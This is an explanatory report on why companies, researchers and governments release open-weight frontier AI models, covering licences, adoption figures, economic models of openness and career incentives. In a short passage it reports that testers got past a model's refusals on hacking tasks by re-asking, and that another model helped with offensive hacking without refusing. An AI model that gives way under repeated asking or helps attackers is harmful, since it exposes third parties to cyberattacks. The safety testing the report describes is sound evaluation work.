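# How state and academic incentives shape the release of open-weight frontier models

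## What an open-weight release is and who decides on it

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models can have trillions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and share copies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, Nvidia and Amazon in the United States have all released language models this way. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

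Publishing weights is an older practice than withholding them. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, traces it back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. In 2019 it held back GPT-2's weights for nine months over worries about spam and offensive output. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Closed models became common as companies saw how much money they could make from scarcity, but 51% of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are still open in some fashion.

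### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Hosted access means using a model through its developer's website or programming interface while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. A company can offer hosted access to a model and also release its weights for download. Amazon sells hosted access to its Ergo model through its cloud service Bedrock and lets customers download the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as Millward reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026).

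Open-source AI in the stricter sense requires open weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, for example, has weights under a standard open-source software licence, but the European Open Source AI Index's entry on *Mistral Large 3* records no information about its training data. Outsiders can use and modify such a model, but they cannot check what it learned from or repeat the training. Few developers meet the stricter standard. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#16)*, list Stanford's Marin and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 among the "truly open" models.

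A licence sets the terms on which people may use the weights. Apache 2.0, a common software licence, allows almost anything, including commercial use. Other licences are more restrictive, and one company may use several. RedMonk notes that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a licence that restricts commercial use. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, so it is uncertain how enforceable these licences are. Even a valid licence only restrains people who intend to obey it or whom the developer can find and sue.

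An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a fixed set of scored hacking tasks. Red-teaming means trying to make a model cause harm or fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. Red-teamers testing a hosted model mostly try to get harmful answers past the developer's protections. If the model is open-weight, they also have to retrain it, since anyone who downloads it can do the same.

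### What changes once the weights are out

With hosted access, the developer can use software to screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The developer can also keep logs, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, fix a weakness quickly, or withdraw the model. These controls are not part of the weights, so people who download the weights do not receive them.

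Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this protection stays with a model after release because it is part of the weights. But a user can often undo it with a little further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found it a weak barrier even without retraining. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

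A developer also cannot take the weights back once they are published. It can delete its own download page, but copies will remain on private machines that it cannot see, and their owners can redistribute them. A company that holds its weights back can still publish them later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so doubt about a model's dangers is a reason to wait. A developer will publish at once only if it values the benefits of doing so more than the chance to learn more. According to RedMonk, the weights of a Chinese model usually follow its announcement by 10 to 14 days, while those of many American models take a hundred days or more, and some never appear. RedMonk thinks the delays now have more to do with commerce than with safety reviews.

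The rewards of a release also arrive sooner than the harms. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Misuse remains possible indefinitely, and it largely harms people who had no part in the decision to release. The developer may never learn of these harms because it has no usage logs.

But permanence is part of why users want open weights. One benefit AISI lists is that customers can build on a model that the provider cannot change or discontinue. Customers can also keep private data on their own machines, and some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. A release that the developer could revoke would be safer in one respect but less valuable to many of the people who want it.

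### Why anyone pays for it

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and non-payers can't be excluded. Published weights come close to meeting both conditions. Private firms tend to supply too little of such goods because each would rather use what another has paid for. At first sight, a company that trains an expensive frontier model and then posts the weights online seems to be helping its competitors for free.

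Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, told analysts at its 2025 re:Invent conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," though Amazon released Ergo a year later. He was using "billions" loosely, not giving the cost of a particular training run. RedMonk, which quotes the remark, agrees that many open models have no obvious way to recover their costs.

Some open-weight licences restrict commercial use, and users still need hardware to run the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so hardly anyone can run it on a local machine. Most users will have to pay for computing, but they need not buy it from the developer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points to open-weight laboratories that struggle to raise capital because they give away their main product. If sales of the model do not cover its cost,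 the return has to come from somewhere else, and it may go to people other than the shareholders.

### Who can decide and who can block

Company owners, acting through their executives, hold the most direct power over a release. They choose whether to publish the weights, which model sizes to include, under what licence and how long after launch. Nobody else can lawfully publish a company's private model, so owners can almost always block a release, but they can't undo one once the weights are out.

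The researchers who build a model usually have no formal vote on its release. They can argue for publication, and those whom rivals want to hire can make it a condition of joining or staying. Researchers outside the large companies have more freedom, because anyone can adapt a published model and release the result. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads on its site rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress models to fit cheaper hardware or tune them for a particular job. The original developer does not control which of these versions people run.

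Universities and research funders can publish their own models, as Stanford did with Marin, but they have no authority over a company's model. They do control money and standing within research. They decide what counts towards a degree, a post or a promotion, and what a grant holder must share. They can make their support conditional on openness, testing or both.

Governments can pay for releases, buy the products built on them, or forbid them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Stanford HAI, 2025) concludes that state support contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models but was not the only cause. Forbidding releases is harder, because a government can stop a domestic developer before publication and punish domestic companies for using a foreign model, but it cannot recall published weights from the rest of the world. A ban may also meet opposition at home. In late July 2026, less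 than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. By the end of the following week, 235 companies had backed an open letter against restrictions on open models, according to RedMonk's count.

A company's release requires the owners' consent and the absence of an effective state prohibition. Researchers, universities and funders can only make that consent more or less likely, unless the model is their own. A large gain to a model's authors, for example, therefore explains a company's release only if it influenced the owners' decision.

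### The position in December 2026

The strongest models are closed, but how they compare with open-weight models depends on the test. Amazon (2026) published a comparison when it released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, both above Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 71%. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%, far above Kimi at 35.7% and Ergo at 21.3%. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, whose data it had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, GPT-6 Astra 80.8%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. Amazon chose these tests and had a product to sell, so its ranking of Ergo against other open models deserves some caution, while the lead it concedes to the closed models is more believable.

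The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Ergo, a recent American exception, has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Europe's main open-weight model is Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral published in late October, as The Next Web reported that month. On the tests just described, it scored below both Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro wherever Amazon reported a result for it.

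AISI's July study measured the gap between open and closed models more carefully, for one dangerous skill, hacking. It paired an open model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to estimate a lag of 4 to 8 months in general capability.

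When closed models improve suddenly, an open model can be only a few months behind but much weaker. AISI had seen such a jump in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match it. A later test suggests that they did not do so quickly. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with the attacks.

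Chinese models clearly lead in adoption, though the size of the lead depends on the counting method. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads (about 56% of the total), American models 723 million (about 35%) and European models 163 million (about 8%). Hugging Face reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on its site over the past year, and daily.dev's summary of the same data, *China is winning the open source AI race*, puts the American share at 36.5%. For 2025, The Decoder reports shares of 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States, counting only models in their first year.

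Downloads are a poor measure of how much frontier models are used. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of their total. They did find the same shift in traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, where the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. But a few large American models, including gpt-oss, were far more popular than is normal for their size, which suggests that China's lead is partly due to the number of models its companies release.

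Company download totals need even more care. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million for Alibaba's Qwen family in February, and at that pace six months would bring less than a billion. Either the pace more than tripled or, as seems more likely, Rai's figure includes many models that Lambert and Brand leave out, but Alibaba is well ahead on either count.

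The first step in analysing a particular release is to identify which weights were published, at what size, under which licence, and how long after hosted access began. The next is to list the parties who could have stopped the release and estimate how much more each stood to gain from publishing than from its realistic alternative, which for a company is usually hosted access. The last step is to ask which gain decided the matter, and whether anyone could have made the release depend on safety testing.

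## What a company gains and loses by releasing weights

Releasing weights makes commercial sense only if the company gains more than the access fees it puts at risk. The gains come through other products, later models or damage to a competitor, and economists have only begun to measure them.

### Where the gains come from

A complement is a product that sells better when another gets cheaper. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells the main complement to free models. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) has a section headed "Open Models Power the Ecosystem" and states that inference, the running of trained models, "directly drives revenue". The company plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open source AI gap*. That is a little over $5 billion a year, while Nvidia took in $68.1 billion in the last quarter of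 its 2026 financial year. The spending pays for itself if free models raise Nvidia's chip sales by three or four per cent.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model raised demand for chips and computing, according to DIGITIMES. Huang has an interest in saying so, but chip makers also devote engineering time to supporting open models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp, a free program for running open models on people's own machines. About 800 changes added or improved support for Nvidia's chips, 420 for Apple's, 280 for Intel's and 130 for Huawei's. Independent volunteers made about 65% of all changes in the project's first months, but their share fell to about 30% by 2026 as companies and the project's core team took over more of the work.

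Cloud companies gain in the same way. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China’s AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the signatories of an open letter defending open weights conceded that releasing weights may shrink model makers' margins, but argued that it enlarges the markets for chips, cloud computing and business software. A laboratory that sells only its model has to find another way to gain from a release.

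One place to look is adoption, which matters most to a company that cannot serve all its users itself. American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes the attraction of open weights for a laboratory in that position: outside hosts put their own hardware to work on the model, and its influence grows without further investment by the developer. When Moonshot published the K3 weights in July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks new models, found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. (Tokens are the word fragments in which hosts measure use.)

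Adoption alone earns a company nothing, though. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. An adaptation brings Alibaba money only if its users also rent Alibaba's servers, or if Alibaba learns something from it.

A developer that releases weights hopes to learn from outsiders' work, which is one kind of knowledge spillover. Meta's code for running its first LLaMA model was written for an expensive Nvidia chip. Within weeks of the release in February 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, at no cost to Meta. It stores the weights less precisely so that a small model fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

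Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tried to measure the wider response to LLaMA's release by comparing about 6,400 people who had contributed to language-model research code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with about 4,800 who had worked on popular projects outside AI. In the weeks after the release, the first group's activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the second, depending on the method. Habibi excluded Meta's own staff, and still found a smaller rise when using only data from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. But the field was booming that spring, and Habibi does not claim to have isolated LLaMA's effect. More activity on GitHub also doesn't necessarily mean more work that Meta could use, and Meta's rivals could read the same public code.

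The last commercial gain is that a free model can hurt a competitor's paid one. Meta wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu, *Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026). A company in that position loses little when the price of model access falls, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose a lot. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that hosted open models generally cost less than a tenth of what the frontier laboratories charge per token, and compares them to generic drugs that hold down the price of branded ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace where the share of open models moved with their price and capability relative to closed ones, so the two do seem to compete. It is much harder to show that a company released a model for this purpose, because prices would fall just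 as far if it had some other reason.

### What the company gives up

Moonshot gains adoption when other companies host its model, but those companies collect the access fees. Its licence for the earlier K2 model asked only that the largest commercial users display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, which Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

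Moonshot has been asking for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage in August. Some smaller clouds had already agreed to share revenue, but the larger ones had yet to settle how to audit token use, according to *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). At K3's list price, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 of each $15 that a host charges for output. When a customer used a host instead of buying from Moonshot, Moonshot would lose less profit than revenue, because the host would pay for the computing.

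Alibaba has tried to recover fees another way, by offering the most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, according to Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope*. The sums at stake across the industry may be large. *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, puts open models at about a third of usage but only 4% of the value captured.

The second loss is that released weights can help rivals. Nvidia's *Open Secret* acknowledges that the company built its Llama-Nemotron models on Meta's Llama, used DeepSeek R1 to develop training data for mathematics, code and reasoning, and sees OpenAI's gpt-oss as a way to strengthen its data further. Nvidia's Nemotron models now compete for users with models from all three developers. Such reuse is not always clearly a loss. When Cursor, a maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Moonshot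 publicly congratulated it and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

### A small lead favours release

Habibi describes a firm that weighs these gains and losses in each period and decides whether to release its model's weights. A release is permanent. The firm's model has quality *q*, which is higher than that of the best free alternative. The firm also owns some share of all the applications that could use a language model, such as search engines, office software and social networks.

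If it releases the model, it earns no access fees, but every user's work helps to improve the model:

value if open = profit from own applications + β × next period's value if open

next period's quality = *q* + ψ × own work + φ × outsiders' work

Here β is the weight that the firm puts on the future. The terms ψ and φ measure how effectively the firm's own work and outsiders' work improve a model. If the firm keeps the model closed, it collects fees and can still release later, but it improves the model alone. Outsiders who choose the free alternative make that one better instead:

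value if closed = profit from own applications + access fees + β × the better of opening or staying closed next period

next period's quality = *q* + ψ × own work

free alternative's next quality = its current quality + φ × its users' work

The firm releases its weights or keeps them closed, depending on which has the higher value to it. Customers can always use the free alternative, so they will pay only for the difference in quality. A firm with a small lead would collect little in fees and does better by releasing its model for outsiders to improve, while a firm with a large lead does better by charging. Habibi proves that when the values of releasing and staying closed cross at some level of quality, the firm releases below that level and stays closed above it. If outsiders contribute very little (a small φ), the firm keeps its model closed even with a slight lead.

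The incentive to release also depends on how large a share of the applications a firm owns, and it is strongest in the middle of the range. A firm with few applications of its own gains little from a better model and prefers to charge fees, while a firm that owns most of them does most of the improving anyway and hardly needs outsiders. Habibi places the largest technology companies in the middle, because language models have uses far beyond any one company's products.

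The same reasoning suggests that a firm may come to favour restrictions on open models as its lead grows, because it gains from a strong open-source community when its lead is small but from a weak one when its lead is large.

Habibi tested the main prediction on 86 models, using their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test marked out of 100. Each additional 10 points of lead over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release. After accounting for the lead, Habibi found no association between a model's absolute score and its release. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release than others, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to release than other for-profit firms. The result for the lead fits the theory well, though it is a correlation. The result for large firms rests on only those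 three companies. Because the paper dates from January 2025, the sample contains none of the Chinese models that lead the open field today.

### Openness as a way to keep or lose a customer

The firm in Habibi's analysis is concerned about users who choose the free alternative from the start. In a paper last revised in November 2026, Xu and colleagues study a customer that has already built on a model and might leave. Their game has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer sells access to its model to a deployer, which builds an application on it. In the second period, an entrant offers the deployer a rival model at a low fee.

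The incumbent moves first, choosing a high or low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness here covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and permissions. The deployer then decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model. The cost of that effort depends on which model it uses:

- in the first period, *cQ*² / (1 + η)
- in the second period, if it stays, *cQ*² / ((1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + incumbent's new openness))
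- in the second period, if it switches, *cQ*² / ((1 + η)(1 + entrant's openness))

The letter *c* scales costs, and *Q*₁ is the first-period effort. The incumbent's original openness lowers the cost of switching because published tools and know-how also help with a rival's model. But the deployer has also gained experience that is useful only with the incumbent's model, and *k* measures how valuable that experience is. In the second and last period, both developers charge the low fee and open fully. The deployer then stays with the incumbent if *kQ*₁ is at least as large as η, meaning that its experience is worth at least as much as what the incumbent has given away.

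The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under "Harvest", it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under "Defend", it charges a high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays. Under "Dominate", it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that the deployer stays even though the model is fairly open. The values below come from applying Xu and colleagues' formulas to the numbers in one of their illustrations.

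| Strategy | Value of experience, *k* | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Deployer's second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | entrant's |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | incumbent's |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | incumbent's |

A developer becomes much less open once it is worth trying to keep a customer, then becomes more open again as experience with the model ties the customer more closely to it. A very open developer may therefore have given up on its customers' future business or may be confident of keeping it.

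Xu and colleagues then consider a government rule requiring full openness. The rule changes nothing under Harvest and benefits society under Defend. Under Dominate, it causes a problem because the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and switches to the high one. In the same illustration with *k* = 0.26, the fee without the rule is 0.5, openness is already 1.41, and the deployer's effort is 5.4 in the first period and 13.6 in the second. With the rule, the fee rises to 2.5, and effort is 3.1 in the first period and 14.1 in the second. The second-period gain does not make up for the first-period loss, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

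In this illustration the trap is narrow. It exists only when *k* lies between about 0.257 and 0.267, where the range that the paper allows comes to an end. At 0.25 the same rule raises welfare. The trap can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model. It gives a regulator a reason to watch how fees respond to an openness rule, and a weak reason to reject the rule. (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a different question, how developers respond to legal definitions of "open".)

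A subsidy for the deployer's use of the model can also backfire. In the paper's example, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5 per unit of use. For some values of *k*, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Dominate to Defend, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8 and gets a less open model. For other values, it moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and both developers, the deployer and consumers all gain, not counting the cost to taxpayers. Xu and colleagues also consider a merger between the incumbent and the deployer. It removes the fee between them but ties the deployer to one model, so it helps when experience is valuable and can do harm otherwise.

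The game fits open weights less well than its terminology implies, because it assumes that the incumbent sets the price of using its model however open the model is. Once weights are public under a permissive licence, any host can undercut that price, so a company could not combine full openness with a high fee, as Harvest requires. It could under a licence like K3's, which makes large hosts negotiate. The game also treats the competing models as equally capable, which leaves out the quality lead that Habibi's whole argument depends on.

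### Estimating what openness is worth

Neither theory shows how large the gains are in practice. Jamison and Yu try to find out from 95 open models on Hugging Face. The models come from five owners (Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI), and the data run from July 2023 to October 2025. They write an owner's profit from a model in one period as:

Π = ϕΛ*s* − (κ/2)*O*² − μe^(−z(q̄ − q))*O* − C(*q*)

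The first term is income. The market has size Λ, the model's share of it is *s*, and each adopter is worth ϕ to the owner, mainly through sales of complements. The second term is the ordinary cost of openness, *O*, which rises at an increasing rate as the owner reveals more for others to copy. The third is a penalty for being near the frontier, which depends on the gap between the best model's quality, q̄, and the model's own quality, *q*. With no gap, the penalty is μ*O*. When *z* is 20, as in the paper's simulations, a gap of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1 reduces the penalty to 14% of μ*O*. The last term is the cost of producing the model.

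To measure *O*, Jamison and Yu scored each model 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of six criteria and averaged the scores. The criteria are the availability of the weights, the licence, disclosure of the training data, disclosure of the design, ease of further training and ease of running the model. They measured quality with an index of test scores by the firm Artificial Analysis, and adoption by the number of developers who built on a model each month.

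More openness raised adoption for most models, but by less for better ones. The effect of *O* on the logarithm of a model's share, relative to the share of developers who chose none of these models, is 6.453 − 14.923*q*. This is about 3.9 at the median quality of 0.169, zero near 0.43, and about −2.1 for the best model in the data, at 0.575. Raising one of the six scores by half a point goes with about 39% more adoption for the median model and 16% less for the best one. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for good models because they are often too large for developers to run themselves, but they do not test this explanation.

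They then estimate that a hundred more developers building on one generation of a model are associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the quality of the next. The average model in this part of the data had 24 such developers, which implies a gain of about 0.01.

A profit-maximising owner adds openness until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Jamison and Yu find that short-run benefits cover less than half of the costs of openness, and conclude that owners expect the rest later, from better models and a larger base of developers. Among the four owners they examined separately, short-run income clearly mattered only for Qwen, which makes sense for a company with a cloud business.

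### How much the estimate can bear

Jamison and Yu infer that long-run value without observing any later profits. They assume that whatever short-run income does not explain is an expected future gain. Their equation has no term for state support, or for the career rewards that the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole described among open-source programmers. If a company publishes because its best researchers insist on it, or because a government favours companies that do, their estimate counts the effect as long-run commercial value.

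This is more likely because the long-run term equals the short-run term multiplied by the quality of the owner's next model, a discount for time and a constant. The two terms can be separated in the data mainly through differences in the quality of the next models. An owner with talented staff or generous state backing would tend to have better next models whether or not it had learned anything from outsiders.

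The evidence that owners learned from outsiders is thin. It comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Jamison and Yu group the errors in that estimate by owner, which tends to overstate precision when there are five owners at most. A weaker spillover would not have undermined the main result. If the true effect were a tenth as large, the estimated value of future quality would be ten times higher, and the equation would fit equally well.

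The amounts also depend on a starting assumption. Jamison and Yu calculate the costs of openness by assuming that each adopter is worth 2.5 to the owner, but their next step estimates that value at 0.03. They tried feeding the estimate back in until the two values agreed, but the procedure was unstable. With starting values of 1 and 5, they still needed a long-run term to explain the choices, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

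Jamison and Yu scored openness by hand, and two of the ten examples they print look wrong. Their rules give Meta's Llama licences 0.5, but they gave Llama 3.2 3B a 1. The six scores for Mistral Large average 0.33, but the paper lists 0.416. Models also lose points for being hard to run or retrain, which depends partly on their size. DeepSeek R1 gets 0 for ease of further training, though DeepSeek withheld nothing that would make its weights easier to retrain on a small machine. Some of the apparent link between high quality and low openness may therefore arise because better models are bigger.

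The estimate shows only that immediate income does not fully explain how open these five owners were. It cannot identify what else contributed.

### Do companies close as they near the frontier?

Habibi predicts that a company becomes less open as its lead over the best open model grows. Jamison and Yu predict that this happens as its gap to the best model of any kind shrinks. The two predictions conflict when a company's model is well ahead of every open rival but still far behind the closed ones.

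The evidence for the first version is stronger. Jamison and Yu estimated their penalty for nearness to the frontier, μ, at about zero. They explain that the falling effect of openness on adoption had already accounted for most of the same variation, which is plausible but leaves the penalty untested. Every model in their data has public weights, so all of them score 1 on that part of the index. The index can therefore show whether owners of better models chose tighter licences or disclosed less, but not whether a company will publish the weights at all. Habibi's 86 models include both released and unreleased ones, so they bear directly on that question.

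Meta's decision to withhold the weights of its 2026 model Muse Spark fits the prediction, as does the tightening of licences that Alderson sees across most of the industry, with DeepSeek as an exception. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with it, because Artificial Analysis ranked the model third among all models that month and judged it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

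Part of the answer is the licence, which let Moonshot publish the weights and still claim fees from large hosts. The other part is that Moonshot almost certainly lacked the chips to serve every customer willing to pay, as a closed developer can in all three models. It therefore lost little by giving up fees from customers it could not have served. If this explanation is right, Moonshot is likely to tighten its terms further, or stop releasing its best weights, once it has enough chips to meet demand on its own.

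## What researchers gain in career and reputation

The people who build a model rarely own the company that releases it, so they benefit from its chip sales, cloud revenue or access fees only through their pay. A release can also reward them directly, because outsiders can use their work and judge them by it. Much of the evidence on this kind of reward comes from programmers who write free software.

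### Working for an audience

Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why thousands of skilled programmers would contribute to a public good without pay. They doubted that altruism was the answer. Many of the beneficiaries were large companies, and nobody had explained why programmers should be more generous than people in other industries. They treated joining a project like any other decision about work:

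net benefit = immediate payoff + delayed payoff

A programmer's immediate net benefit is what they gain from the work now, minus what they give up to do it. The gains include wages and fixing a fault in a program they use. The programmer mainly gives up time, which matters less if the work is fun.

The delayed payoff has two parts. One is the career incentive: job offers, shares in companies and easier access to venture capital. The other is recognition by peers. The two can pull apart, since someone who cares mainly about peers may turn down money and may want to impress different people. But in both cases the programmer is displaying talent to an audience, so Lerner and Tirole group them as the signalling incentive. They expect it to be stronger when:

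- the relevant audience can see the performance more easily
- effort has a larger effect on performance
- performance reveals more about talent

Open-source software shows outsiders more about a programmer's work and ability than commercial software does. They can read the code, see who wrote each part, and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever. Contributors also have no supervisor, so the result is easier to credit to them. The incentive to build a reputation this way is weaker for work that other programmers hardly notice, such as documentation.

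The need for an audience also produces fads. A programmer who wants to be noticed will join a project that others seem likely to join, and the others reason in the same way, so one project can flourish while an equally good one attracts nobody. Lerner and Tirole see the same pattern in academic research, where some fields are neglected for years while others of no greater interest attract many researchers. Fads misallocate effort, but they also give people a strong reason to do good work, because many others will examine it. Contributors can also leave quickly, as many developers of the open-source project XEmacs appear to have done when its popularity first dipped.

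Spiegel (2005), in *The Incentive To Participate In Open Source Projects*, turned the argument into a formal model and found that it needs a qualification. Employers in the model cannot tell talented programmers from untalented ones, but they sometimes see one succeed in an open project. A talented programmer chooses an effort *e* and succeeds with probability *p*(*e*), while an untalented one succeeds with a fixed probability *p*₀. Employers notice a success with probability *v*. The talented programmer keeps adding effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost, which is 1 per unit:

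*v* × *p*′(*e*) × Δ × *w* = 1

Here *p*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort increases the chance of success, and *w* is the pay of someone known to be talented. Δ is how much a visible success changes employers' estimate of the chance that the programmer is talented.

The size of Δ depends on what employers expect. If they believe that talented programmers make no effort, they attribute any success to luck, and Δ is zero. Programmers then have no reason to make an effort, which confirms the belief. This outcome is always possible. There may also be outcomes in which talented programmers do make an effort, but half of those are unstable. Spiegel proves that the three conditions strengthen the incentive only when programmers start from a stable outcome with effort, so showing a project to more people will not make it a test of talent if nobody already regards it as one.

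The formulas also imply that visibility affects the reward for success in two ways. Suppose that half of all programmers are talented, and that they succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 20% of the time. If employers notice every success, each one raises a programmer's expected pay by 42% of *w*. If they notice only half, the average gain falls to 16% of *w*. Half of the successes then add nothing to pay, and the rest add less because employers can no longer be sure that a programmer with no visible success has failed.

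### Do employers pay for the signal?

Economists could test the theory on the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees a widely used web server, because it ranks its contributors. *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) describes the ranks, starting with developers, who have contributed something. Developers with a record of significant work can become committers, who may change the official code directly. Above them are the members of the foundation, its project committees and its board.

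*Economic Returns to Open Source Participation* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) studied the wages of 147 open-source contributors in the United States between 1999 and 2002. It compared each person's pay across years, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as intelligence, and adjusted for experience, education, type of employer and job changes. Higher ranks were associated with 13 to 27% higher pay, or, converted exactly, 14% for committers and 29% for people above them. Pay hardly varied with the amount of code a person had contributed or with reaching the lowest rank, which took a single contribution.

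Hann and colleagues think employers rely on a rank awarded by skilled peers because they find the code, though public, too hard to judge. Their method cannot rule out that a programmer who was improving quickly might have won a promotion at Apache and a pay rise at work in the same period, without one causing the other. A later version of the study, *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013), covered six years and estimated the pay gain at up to 18%. People who managed Apache projects earned a further premium if their paid job was also in IT management.

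Bitzer, Geishecker and Schröder (2017) present the main challenge in *Is there a wage premium for volunteer OSS engagement?* They found no premium for volunteer open-source work, although some 70% of contributors believed that it helped their careers. They argue that too many people contribute for fun or out of altruism for employers to learn much from the work. Their finding conflicts less with the Apache results than it seems to, because contributing did not raise pay there either. Apache's premium went to people whom qualified judges had promoted. The belief that contributing helps a career may explain behaviour better than the premium does, since people who wrongly expect a reward will still work for it.

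### What programmers do when they want a job

Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, looked at behaviour instead of pay. If programmers contribute partly to impress employers, they should contribute more while looking for a job. But many people who change jobs also move to another city, and moving takes up time they might have spent programming. Comparing them with people who did not move would mix the effect of job seeking with the effect of moving.

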